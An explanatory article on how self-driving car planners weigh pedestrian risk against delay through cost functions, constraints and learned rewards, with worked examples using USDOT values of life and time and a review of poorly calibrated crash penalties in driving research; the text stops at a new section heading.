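# Setting a self-driving car's decisions by assigning costs, and how infinite costs distort its driving

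## How a self-driving car chooses between options

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and laser scanners, and its software predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go next. Another part of the software, the planner, then chooses a route, a manoeuvre and an exact path. The options usually differ in several ways. The quicker path may pass closer to a cyclist, so the planner needs a way to compare a second of delay with a small risk of hitting someone. Engineers can assign a cost to each kind of outcome and have the planner pick the option with the lowest total cost, or they can rule out some outcomes altogether.

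Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crosswalk where a parked van hides part of the pavement, and someone may be about to step out from behind the van. If the car slows to walking pace, it can stop for nearly anyone, but its passengers and the drivers behind lose a few seconds. If it keeps its speed, nobody loses any time, but on rare occasions a person gets hurt.

Writing on the ethics of self-driving cars has often focused on the "trolley case", a rarer event in which a crash is certain and the car can only choose whom to hit. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that the crosswalk deserves more of that attention. He doubts that a car facing an unavoidable crash would often have enough control to choose whom to hit. Trolley cases also assume known outcomes, while a real planner has only probabilities. He accepts that even rare cases will happen over enough miles,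 so his objection is not that trolley cases are rare.

His positive argument rests on what he calls specificity and scale. Specificity matters because a human driver can slow down by feel, but a program needs an exact figure, and the right figure depends on details such as whether another car is close behind and how many people walk in that neighbourhood at that hour. Scale matters because one person's habits at crosswalks make little difference, but a software setting applies to every car that runs it, at every crosswalk, so small differences add up to a sizeable number of injuries and deaths. A shorter version of the argument, the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, adds that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs into the road at the last second, and that walking pace is far too slow for traffic. Any speed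 that people would accept therefore trades some safety for mobility, even if nobody has written that trade down.

### Route, manoeuvre, trajectory

Planners commonly work on three levels, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) sets out as route planning, behaviour planning and trajectory planning.

Route planning finds a way from start to destination. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, treats the road network as junctions joined by segments, gives each segment a length, and finds the chain of segments with the smallest total length. If travel time or energy use replaces length, the same procedure finds the quickest or most energy-efficient route. An engineer could also add a penalty for risk, such as on the streets around a school at closing time.

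Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as following the car ahead, changing lanes or yielding. The right choice depends on other people's intentions, which the planner cannot observe. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that behaviour planners often rely on probabilistic models for this reason. One such model, the partially observable Markov decision process, lists the situations the car might be in (someone behind the van, no one behind the van) and gives each a probability. It updates those probabilities as new sensor readings arrive and looks for the course of action with the best expected result over the coming steps. This kind of planning is central to Roff's case against trolley problems in *The folly of trolleys* (2018). She argues that the car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, and that the engineer's moral influence lies in the rewards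 and costs that steer the whole sequence.

Trajectory planning turns the manoeuvre into a path with a speed at each point. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a research planner from the chip company NVIDIA that outputs 64 points at a time, ten for each second, which covers a little over six seconds of driving.

### Costs

A cost function is a formula that gives each option one number, the lower the better. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a very small one. The car has a desired path, such as the centre of its lane, and should follow it without jerking the wheel:

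$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

The planner evaluates N moments in the near future. At each moment, e is the distance between the car's predicted position and the desired path, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum adds up the squared distances. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, so being one metre off at one moment adds as much to the total as being half a metre off at four. The second sum adds up how much the steering angle changes from each moment to the next. C₁ and C₂ are weights, the multipliers that set how much each kind of outcome counts.

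Suppose the car has just passed a pothole and must return to the centre of its lane, either sharply or gently. The two options might compare as follows, using invented figures.

| Way back to the centre | Sum of squared errors | Total steering change (degrees) | Cost if C₁ = 10, C₂ = 0.5 | Cost if C₁ = 10, C₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.2 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Gentle | 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

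With the lower weight on steering, the car chooses the sharp correction. Doubling that weight gives the gentle correction the lower total cost, so the car returns slowly instead. If C₁ also doubles, to 20, the car chooses the sharp correction again, at a cost of 16 against 20, because only the ratio between the weights affects the choice. Gerdes and Thornton note that a weight can represent a real expense, such as wear on the steering, or can just be a number that an engineer adjusts until the car drives well. They also imagine setting the weights differently for different vehicles, so that a taxi gives more weight to its passengers' comfort and an ambulance keeps a wider margin around pedestrians.

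The pothole example treats the outcome of each option as known. At the crosswalk the outcomes are uncertain, so the planner compares expected costs. It multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Say a collision costs 50,000 units and slowing down costs 3 units of delay. If a person steps out, the car hits them with a probability of 20% at full speed and 1% after slowing. If the chance that someone steps out is 1 in 1,000, keeping speed has an expected cost of 0.001 × 0.2 × 50,000 = 10. Slowing has an expected cost of 0.001 × 0.01 × 50,000 + 3 = 3.5, so the car slows. On an empty street at night, where the chance is perhaps 1 in 10,000, the expected costs are 1 and 3.05, so the car keeps its speed. The switch comes at about 1 in 3,200. This threshold follows from the costs and probabilities and isn't set directly, so settings that look harmless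 can permit behavior their author never considered.

### Constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered. Some hard constraints come from physics, such as that no trajectory may require more braking than the tyres can deliver. Others express a rule, such as that the car must not cross a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton observe that the mathematics is the same in both cases. The planner discards every trajectory that crosses the line and compares costs only among the rest, so it will never choose to cross the line, however much time that would save.

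Hard constraints can conflict. For example, a crate might fall off a lorry too close for the car to stop, and the car can only avoid it by crossing the double yellow line. If the planner has hard constraints against both collisions and crossing the line, no option satisfies both, and engineers call the problem infeasible. The software still has to output something, because the car is moving. Each added constraint makes infeasibility more likely.

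The usual remedy is a soft constraint, a condition that the car may break at a stated, usually high, cost. Typically, the engineer lets the car cross the line by some distance s and adds a term ρ·s to the cost function, where ρ is a large number. As long as the car has a reasonable trajectory that stays behind the line, s remains zero. When the crate leaves no such trajectory, the planner crosses the line by as little as it can. Engineers can give each constraint a different ρ, so that the planner breaks those with lower values first. The choice between hard and soft constraints visibly affects driving even in ordinary situations. In a simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, a car with hard lane boundaries stopped behind an obstacle in its lane.

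When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a stable stopped state, officially called the minimal risk condition. If heavy spray blinds its sensors on a motorway, for instance, the car might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop with its hazard lights on. The safety of this state depends a good deal on where the car stops.

Gerdes and Thornton's main philosophical claim is that these two tools match two familiar kinds of ethics. Minimising a cost function corresponds to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. A constraint corresponds to deontology, which holds that some rules bind whatever the results. They prefer to express the duty to avoid pedestrians as a rule that applies however abrupt the steering must be, rather than as a cost a million times greater than that of a sharp turn of the wheel. Weights so far apart can make the calculation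 numerically unstable, and treating the duty as a trade-off hides what everyone takes to be a clear priority.

The proposal is to treat traffic law mostly as a cost, since people already do. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and other drivers expect them to. The resulting system combines rules against collisions with costs for most other things. If the rules are soft constraints, the car goes back to weighing consequences whenever they conflict.

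The analogy is a good guide to how the software is built, but it makes the constraint seem a little stronger than it is. Unlike a moral rule against hitting people, which concerns what happens, a planner's constraint concerns what the software predicts will happen, so a trajectory that meets it can still end in a collision if the pedestrian does something unforeseen. At the crosswalk the probability of a collision is never exactly zero, so someone has to decide how small a probability the rule may ignore. For a related reason, Gerdes and Thornton recommend rules about collisions over rules about injury, because sensors can roughly sort objects into pedestrians and cars but cannot determine how badly a given person would be hurt.

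### Costs in planners that learn

In the planner that Gerdes and Thornton describe, an engineer writes the formula and the car minimises it on the road. Many planners of 2025 and 2026 are instead neural networks that engineers train on large amounts of driving data. In "end-to-end" designs, which take this approach furthest, a single network turns sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that build them.

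Most end-to-end systems learn by imitating logs of human driving, according to *DriveZero* (2026). A planner trained only this way has no explicit weights for delay or risk. It learns whatever trade-offs the recorded drivers made between them, including ones that no one would defend. For example, Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied with the pedestrian's age, race and income.

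Developers return to explicit costs when they go beyond imitation, which *SimWAM* (2026) says reflects the overall quality of driving only indirectly. In reinforcement learning, the network produces trajectories, a reward function (a cost function with the sign reversed) scores them, and training shifts the network towards those that score well. The trajectory part of *Alpamayo-R1*'s reward has three terms: the squared distance from an expert driver's path, a penalty for a collision, and a penalty for jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). Apart from the collision term, this is close to the 2016 formula, with a recorded human drive in place of the lane centre.

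*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that a system called Qwen-Drive was trained with weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time to collision and 2 for comfort, plus a reward for staying near the logged trajectory. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if everyone kept moving as they were. If each term runs from 0 to 1, as is common in such scores, scoring 0 on progress loses as many points as scoring 0 on both time to collision and comfort.

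Scores often handle collisions with a gate, a factor that multiplies the rest of the score and can reduce it to zero. The PDMS, a widely used benchmark score, has gates for collisions and for leaving the drivable area, and *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses it directly as the reward in the first phase of training. In training, a zero is a very low reward, so the network learns to avoid what earned it and collisions become rarer. This doesn't prohibit collisions, because the procedure doesn't check trajectories once the car is on the road.

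*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes an early planner with an onboard safety check, from the self-driving company Motional. The planner proposes a varied set of trajectories, a simple safety filter removes some, and a learned model scores the rest. The filter acts as a hard constraint and the score as a cost function, although the scoring is learned from human driving. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a similar division between proposing behaviours and ranking them, and Aurora treats the clear rules of the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver must follow. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a network predicts the future that would follow each candidate trajectory. A cost function then compares these predictions and selects a trajectory, using a weighted formula for safety margin,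 progress and comfort, with a gate for predicted collisions.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses costs and constraints at different stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes rewards and penalties during training in simulation, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the trained network produces. That layer tests them against traffic laws and "hard physics-based constraints", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Neither post states the limits or explains how the car handles infeasibility, when every proposed trajectory fails the check. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar, though Axios notes that the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

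Developers also use costs to rank planners in tests, and a reward that produces high scores in one kind of test can train a planner that does poorly in another. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared rewards for a planner that had first learned by imitation. A reward that scored only the planned trajectory produced the best results in open-loop tests, which grade plans against recorded scenes. In closed-loop tests, where the car carries out its plans, the same planner had the lowest success rate, 78.1%. A reward based on the car's motion as it carried out the plan raised the rate to 94.4%. Most of the trajectory reward's open-loop gain over imitation came from the comfort term, while progress fell slightly. The trajectory reward also barely responded to errors in the first segment of a plan, which is the part the car drives before it plans again. Making that segment one metre per second faster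 in recorded human trajectories changed the score by less than 0.001 on average.

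## Pricing harm: pedestrian risk against delay and congestion

The crosswalk example used invented costs of 50,000 units for a collision and 3 for slowing down. To use real figures, an engineer has to turn sensor readings into a probability of injury, then express the costs of injury and delay in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice because governments already put money values on road deaths and travel time when they decide which roads to build.

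### From a sensor reading to a price

The calculation starts with the chance that someone will be in the car's path. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) describes a car that is 90% sure a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and estimates from her movements a 70% chance that she will run into the road. If the 70% assumes she is really there, the chance of a person in the road is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

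A car's sensors may not detect a pedestrian behind a parked van, so the planner has to rely on how often people step out at such places. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* models a hidden crosswalk as a partially observable Markov decision process and uses the model to compute when the car should speed up or brake. A pedestrian whom the sensors miss adds nothing to the expected cost, so poor perception makes a street look safer than it is. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues therefore want laser scanners to give crosswalks priority, since missing a pedestrian does far more harm than missing a distant car.

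The next factor is the impact speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when someone steps out 12 metres ahead. If the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car covers almost 7 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. From 30 km/h, the same car stops in about 9 metres, before it reaches the pedestrian.

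Impact speed largely determines whether the pedestrian survives. Brian Tefft's 2011 study of American crashes for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety put the average risk of death at 10% for a pedestrian hit at 37 km/h, 25% at 51 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 75% at 80 km/h. The risk varies greatly from person to person, and Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old.

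At 40 km/h the risk of death is a little above 10%, say 12%. If someone steps out at that distance once in a million passes, the expected number of deaths per pass is 0.000001 × 0.12. At 14 million dollars a death, that costs 1.68 dollars. The planner repeats the calculation for people who step out nearer or further away, adds the results, and adds the price of everyone's time:

$$\text{cost of a speed} = V \sum_i p_i \, d(v_i) + w \, n \, t$$

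Here pᵢ is the chance of possible collision i, and d(vᵢ) is the chance of death at its impact speed, vᵢ. V is the price of a death, and w is the price of an hour of one person's time. Driving the stretch of road at the chosen speed takes t hours, and n people spend that time on it, including those held up behind.

### The price of a life and the price of an hour

The 14 million dollars is close to an official figure for what economists call the value of a statistical life. This is the amount a government counts as the benefit of small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 14.2 million dollars, and on average one fewer of them would die.

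The United States Department of Transportation (USDOT) values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure comes from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026. The method dates from USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which started at 9.1 million dollars for 2012. USDOT has since raised the value to reflect changes in prices and real incomes.

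The value is meant for small risks spread over many people. Goodall points out that paying 9.4 million dollars, the figure he used, doesn't make it legal to kill someone, and that most people don't consult the figure when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that the price of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That would hardly change the parked-van case, where the probabilities are tiny, but the car would treat a person in plain view and serious danger more as people expect. But one manoeuvre with a 10% chance of killing someone would then cost more than ten manoeuvres with a 1% chance each, so the total for a street would depend on whether the software evaluated the street as a whole or in short pieces.

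USDOT also puts a price on time, partly because safety measures can slow people down, as *The Value of Travel Time Savings* (2016) notes. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* describes the traditional method, which sets the price as a percentage of hourly income that varies with the kind of trip. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, uses $21.80 per person per hour and an average of 1.52 people per car. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists the federal values as $21.80 for local personal trips and $28.20 for personal trips between cities. It adds that federal guidance counts waiting time double, which might apply to people waiting for a late driverless taxi.

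For the slides' base year of 2024, a statistical life is worth 13.7 million dollars. Dividing that by 21.80 dollars per hour gives about 630,000 hours, so USDOT counts one expected death as equal to roughly 72 years of travel time.

One of the slides' examples applies the planner's calculation on a larger scale. A railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. Separating the road from the railway would end both the delays and the deaths. USDOT values the time saved at 2/60 × 1,000 × 21.80 × 1.52 × 365, or 403,155 dollars a year, and the lives saved at 0.7 × 13.7 million, or 9.59 million dollars a year. Saved lives therefore make up 96% of the benefit. Over ten years, with future benefits discounted at 7% a year, the total benefit exceeds the project's 50-million-dollar cost, though the time savings alone would fall far short of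 it. The project would break even if a life were valued at about 9.6 million dollars.

### Delay to the vehicles behind

A slow or stationary car also delays the people behind it, and their time has the same price. Suppose a driverless taxi blocks a lane for two minutes while a car arrives behind it every ten seconds. Twelve cars queue up, and the average wait is about one minute, because the first car waits almost the full two minutes and the last hardly waits. At 1.52 people per car and 21.80 dollars an hour, the delay costs about 6.60 dollars. A four-minute blockage catches twice as many cars and holds each of them twice as long on average, so it costs four times as much, about 26.50 dollars. The time the queue takes to clear adds to both figures. A flat rate per minute of standing still would therefore badly underprice a long blockage.

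The planner should count only the delay that the car causes. If the next traffic light is red anyway, the drivers behind may lose no time when the car slows down.

Counting vehicles works for braking and lane changes, where the car can detect at least some of the queue. For route choice, the planner could add a congestion cost for each mile on a busy road, since every additional car slows the others a little. USDOT publishes per-mile congestion values, intended for projects that shift people between modes of transport.

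### A worked table in a Google patent

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), which Google patented as US 8,781,669, contains a complete calculation of this kind. In its example, a car has stopped behind a large truck and can't see the traffic light, but could move into the left-hand lane for a better view. Teller and Lombrozo call such a move active sensing, because the car acts to get better information. For each bad event that might follow, they multiply its magnitude by its probability to get a penalty.

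| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
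| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties for changing lanes add up to 8, or to 58 if the car plans to turn right at the light. Teller and Lombrozo give full knowledge of the light a value of 100. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the left-hand lane, so changing lanes gains 30. Subtracting 8 leaves a score of 22, which is above their example threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. With a right turn planned, the score is −28 and the car stays where it is.

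The four possible crashes contribute only 6.5 units in total, so a missed turn counts for far more in this decision than all of them together. The proportions look odd when the units are converted into money. If rerouting takes ten minutes for 1.52 people, it costs about 5.50 dollars. One unit is then worth 11 cents, and hitting a pedestrian is priced at about 11,000 dollars. Even if only one such collision in ten were fatal, the deaths alone would average 1.4 million dollars per collision at USDOT's prices.

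These figures do not show what Google thought a pedestrian was worth. Teller and Lombrozo call the details of the scenario illustrative. Elsewhere in the patent they put the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 0.1% in the lane nearest the kerb and 0.07% in the lane nearest the middle, which is 70 to 100 times the probability in the table. Goodall reprints the table and says its magnitudes are only examples, from a system that Google may never have deployed. A patent establishes what its owner claims as an invention, and Google's cars may have run quite different software.

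Goodall presents the calculation as an example of risk management, which weighs harms by their size and probability. Engineers already use it for dangers such as flooding and radiation. He likes it because investigators could request the car's figures after a crash to trace why it acted as it did, and because society could adjust the size assigned to each harm. The mistake over the 11,000 dollars supports him to some extent, since anyone can find it by checking the arithmetic by hand, while a similar mistake in the weights of a neural network would be much harder to spot.

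The patent's table counts only the risks of moving, although a car waiting behind a truck can also get hit. A planner that leaves out the risks of staying put will stay too often, so this choice matters as much as the magnitudes in the table. Teller and Lombrozo mention the alternative of comparing the risks of moving with those of staying.

### Choosing a speed past parked cars

In a hypothetical example, a car has to drive 200 metres past a row of parked cars at 50, 30 or 15 km/h. Its speed affects the travel time of four people, counting those in the car and those held up behind it. Each person's time is valued at 20 dollars an hour, and a death at 14 million dollars.

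| Speed | Time | Chance of killing a pedestrian | Cost of time (dollars) | Expected cost of deaths (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14.4 s | 1 in 10 million | 0.32 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 30 km/h | 24 s | 1 in 100 million | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 15 km/h | 48 s | 1 in 200 million | 1.07 | 0.07 | 1.14 |

The car drives at 30 km/h because slowing from 50 to 30 costs 21 cents in delay and removes 1.26 dollars of pedestrian risk. Slowing further to 15 km/h would cost another 53 cents and remove only 7 cents of risk. USDOT's values of 14.2 million dollars per statistical life and 21.80 dollars per hour of travel time would give the same ranking of the three speeds.

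Two speeds tie when the price of a death equals the extra cost of time at the slower speed divided by the drop in the chance of a death. Between 50 and 30 km/h, that price is 0.213 dollars divided by 0.00000009, or about 2.4 million dollars. Between 30 and 15 km/h, it is 0.533 dollars divided by 0.000000005, or about 107 million dollars. At any price between those two, the car drives at 30 km/h, so many disputes about the value of a life would not change its speed. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission used to value people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about 26 million dollars. It withdrew that rule in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, but the car would drive at 30 km/h under either policy.

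Outside the range, the car chooses a different speed. It drives at 50 km/h if a life is priced at 2 million dollars, and at 15 km/h if the price is 110 million. An infinite price is also above the range. Within the range, the choice stays the same partly because the car has only three speeds to choose from. If it could choose any speed, it would slow down gradually as the price rose. But the total cost changes very little near the best speed, so setting the price somewhat wrong does little damage.

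The number of people delayed can also change which speed is cheapest. With a death still priced at 14 million dollars, 50 km/h becomes the cheapest speed once 24 people are losing time, which is about 16 cars with average occupancy. An empty car with nobody behind it delays no one and should go at 15 km/h. Many people will think it wrong that a pedestrian faces ten times the risk merely because the road is busy, but this follows from adding everyone's costs together without considering what is fair between road users.

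### Whether lives and minutes can share a scale

Some people reject this kind of pricing altogether. They hold that a life and a minute are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both, so asking how many minutes a life is worth is like asking how many kilograms are in an hour. They can add that the official figure doesn't supply the missing unit, because it describes what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, whereas here the passengers save the time and the pedestrian takes the risk.

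The usual reply is that every choice of speed implies a price on life. A car that drives at 30 km/h on this street instead of 15 accepts an extra 1-in-200-million chance of killing someone to save 53 cents' worth of time, so it behaves as if a life were worth less than 107 million dollars. Since it also doesn't drive at 50, it behaves as if a life were worth more than 2.4 million. The car's behavior fits a price in that range even if its engineers never discussed money.

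This is true, but it doesn't show that the engineers had a price in mind or that the price is good. A town might set a 30 km/h limit only because drivers can then stop within the distance they can see. The price implied by the limit would differ from street to street, and the town might reasonably accept that.

Using the same price per death prevented everywhere can save lives without adding delay. Suppose cars on one street drive so cautiously that preventing each death adds 5 million hours of delay, while on another street it would add only 50,000 hours. At 20 dollars an hour, the implied prices are 100 million and 1 million dollars. If cars on the first street speed up enough to save 5 million hours, one more person dies there. If cars on the second street slow down enough to add the same 5 million hours, and the rate holds, 100 fewer people die. Total delay is unchanged, and 99 fewer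 people die overall. Even someone who thinks lives and time can't be compared has good reason to welcome this change, because the argument only compares lives with lives and hours with hours.

The argument does not determine how high the common price should be. It also does not account for where the deaths occur, and the people living on the first street may well object.

### Tiny probabilities and missing harms

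Doubts about the probabilities are harder to answer than doubts about the price. The two are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in all three probabilities of a death has the same effect as a tenfold error in the price. At 14 million dollars a life, 30 km/h remains the best speed unless the true probabilities are more than about 7.6 times higher or 5.9 times lower than the table assumes. If they are ten times higher, 15 km/h is best, with a cost of 1.77 dollars against 1.93 for 30 km/h. If they are ten times lower, 50 km/h is best. With the table's probabilities, 30 km/h is best at any price from about 2.4 to 107 million dollars a life. That is a wide range for the price, but an estimated probability like 1 in 100 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

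Nobody can check a risk of death as small as 1 in 100 million per 200-metre pass by watching one street. That risk means one death per 20 million kilometres of such driving on average, and a reliable estimate would need several deaths. Engineers have to build the figure up from separate steps they can observe directly, such as how often people step into the road and how quickly the car brakes. They can compare the results with more frequent events, like hard braking and minor injuries.

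Uncertainty about the chance of a death can also lower the speed the car should choose. Say an engineer considers it equally likely that the chance at 30 km/h is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10 million. The table's figure, 1 in 100 million, is ten times the lower chance and a tenth of the higher. But expected cost depends on the average of the two, which is about 1 in 20 million because the higher chance contributes nearly all of it. The total for 30 km/h then rises to 1.24 dollars, and if the other rows stay the same, the car should slow to 15 km/h. Goodall notes that some risk analyses record the uncertainty of a probability as a separate quantity. An engineer who enters only a single best guess loses that information and, in this case, picks too high a speed.

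The formula also gives a price of zero to anything it omits, and some omissions are deliberate. In May 2025 USDOT removed the money value of carbon dioxide emissions from its guidance, and Caltrans' comparison now shows a federal value of zero beside California's $48 a ton. USDOT asks grant applicants to explain benefits that are hard to price and to give their size where possible, and its economists consider them alongside the total. No one can do this for a planner while it is driving. A reward written entirely in money, as one proposal for training planners suggests, therefore needs a figure for everything the planner should take into account.

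An engineer can work out how large an omitted harm would have to be to change the decision. In the speed example, 30 km/h is 46 cents cheaper than 15, so the omitted harms would have to be more than 46 cents greater at 30 than at 15 on each pass. Nonfatal injuries are the obvious candidate. If serious injuries cost a tenth as much as deaths and happen ten times as often, they double the risk column. The totals become 3.12, 0.81 and 1.21 dollars, and 30 km/h is still the cheapest. The fear that fast cars cause among people walking or cycling is much harder to price, and it could plausibly make 15 km/h the better choice on a street full of children.

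Sometimes the formula includes an item but uses the wrong price for it. If a stopped car holds up an ambulance with three people inside for two minutes, the delay costs 2.18 dollars at the usual rate. But if the wait raises the patient's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, the right figure is about 14,000 dollars.

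## What published cost settings turn out to accept

Researchers who train planners by reinforcement learning usually pick a reward for progress, a penalty for a crash and perhaps a few smaller terms, rather than starting from monetary costs. Together these numbers determine how heavily a crash counts against progress, even if nobody calculates it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this trade-off for research published between 2017 and 2020. They reviewed 19 papers and chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten described its setup thoroughly, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details. In another of the ten, a collision appeared to be impossible, which left nine reward functions to test.

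### A crash against a parked car

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, so a sensible reward function should score it higher. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

One example is the reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 points for moving entirely into another lane. A crash that does full damage loses it only 0.00002 points, the same amount it earns for 0.02 mm of progress. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate that completing the trip scores 1,003, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0.

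Other settings were less extreme but had the same problem. A highway planner by Min and colleagues (2019) lost 10 points for a crash, gained half a point for overtaking a car and lost a quarter point for changing lanes. Forty overtakings with one lane change each would therefore offset a crash. One of the seven, by Jaritz and colleagues, was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

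These scores don't mean that a trained car would crash on purpose. In the CARLA example, a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the second half, so the car gains by avoiding it. But even if every trip ended in a crash, the car would score higher by setting off than by staying parked.

### The indifference point

The other two reward functions at least scored the parked car above the crash. For these, one can ask how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. If G is the total reward for a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

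$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked score equally on average when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 5/20, or 0.25, which means one successful trip for every three crashes. For each crash, the car completes a third of a trip on average, plus the half trip it drives before crashing. On a 1 km route, that is 0.33 + 0.5, or 0.83 km per collision. Under these scores, a car that crashes more often than that should stay parked.

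The same equation also gives the number of successful trips per crash directly:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{parked})}$$

The top of the fraction is how much worse a crash is than staying parked, and the bottom is how much better a completed trip is than staying parked. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. For a reward function to require that standard on 1 km trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 829,000 times the gain from a completed trip.

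The two reward functions fell far short of this. One, by Isele and colleagues (2018), was for crossing intersections with a blocked view, and its indifference point was 0.11 km per collision. The other, from LeTS-Drive by Cai and colleagues (2019), was the strictest of all. It trained a car to drive through crowds on routes of about 40 metres. A successful drive scored about −31, and a car that stayed parked until time ran out scored −120. The crash penalty grew with the square of the speed, so a crash halfway scored about −2,342. (Knox and colleagues give −515.71, which leaves out the speed term, but their final result matches the larger penalty.) These scores put the indifference point at 25 successful drives per crash, or 1.02 km per collision.

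For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the police-reported crash rate for American drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for the same drivers when drunk. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, accepted about 2,000 times that rate. The comparison is rough, since a simulator counts minor collisions that nobody would report to the police, and the distances depend on assumed route lengths. Correcting for both might narrow the gap a good deal, but probably wouldn't close it.

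### Why the penalties were so low

A planner that learns by trial and error crashes often at first. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash loses 1,000. If the car crashes on one drive in five, it averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −192 points a drive. Staying parked scores 0, so the car learns not to move. It then gets no more practice and never becomes skilled enough to score above 0 by driving. If it crashed only once in 10,000 drives, it would average 9.9 points under the same reward function. A low crash penalty keeps the car driving during the early period when it still crashes often.

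Knox and colleagues agree that this problem is real but don't think it justifies a low penalty in the final reward function. The penalty should describe how bad a crash is, which doesn't change as the car improves. They suggest giving the learner a better starting point, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's skill grows. In the example, even the beginner would average 7 points a drive with a penalty of 5 points. The engineer could raise the penalty to 1,000 once the car crashed on fewer than about one drive in 100, because driving would then still score higher than parking. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and if the engineer raised the penalty too early, the car would go back to staying parked.

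The way researchers tuned their weights also helps to explain the results. Eight of the papers' authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car with some initial weights, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Weights found this way may suit only the simulator and learning algorithm the researcher used. The researcher also judges a crash penalty by whether it produces decent driving in the simulator, rather than by how bad a crash is.

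At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits meant to lead to good outcomes, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These terms can work against safety. For example, a penalty for changing lanes still applies when a lane change would give a pedestrian more room.

### A reward in money

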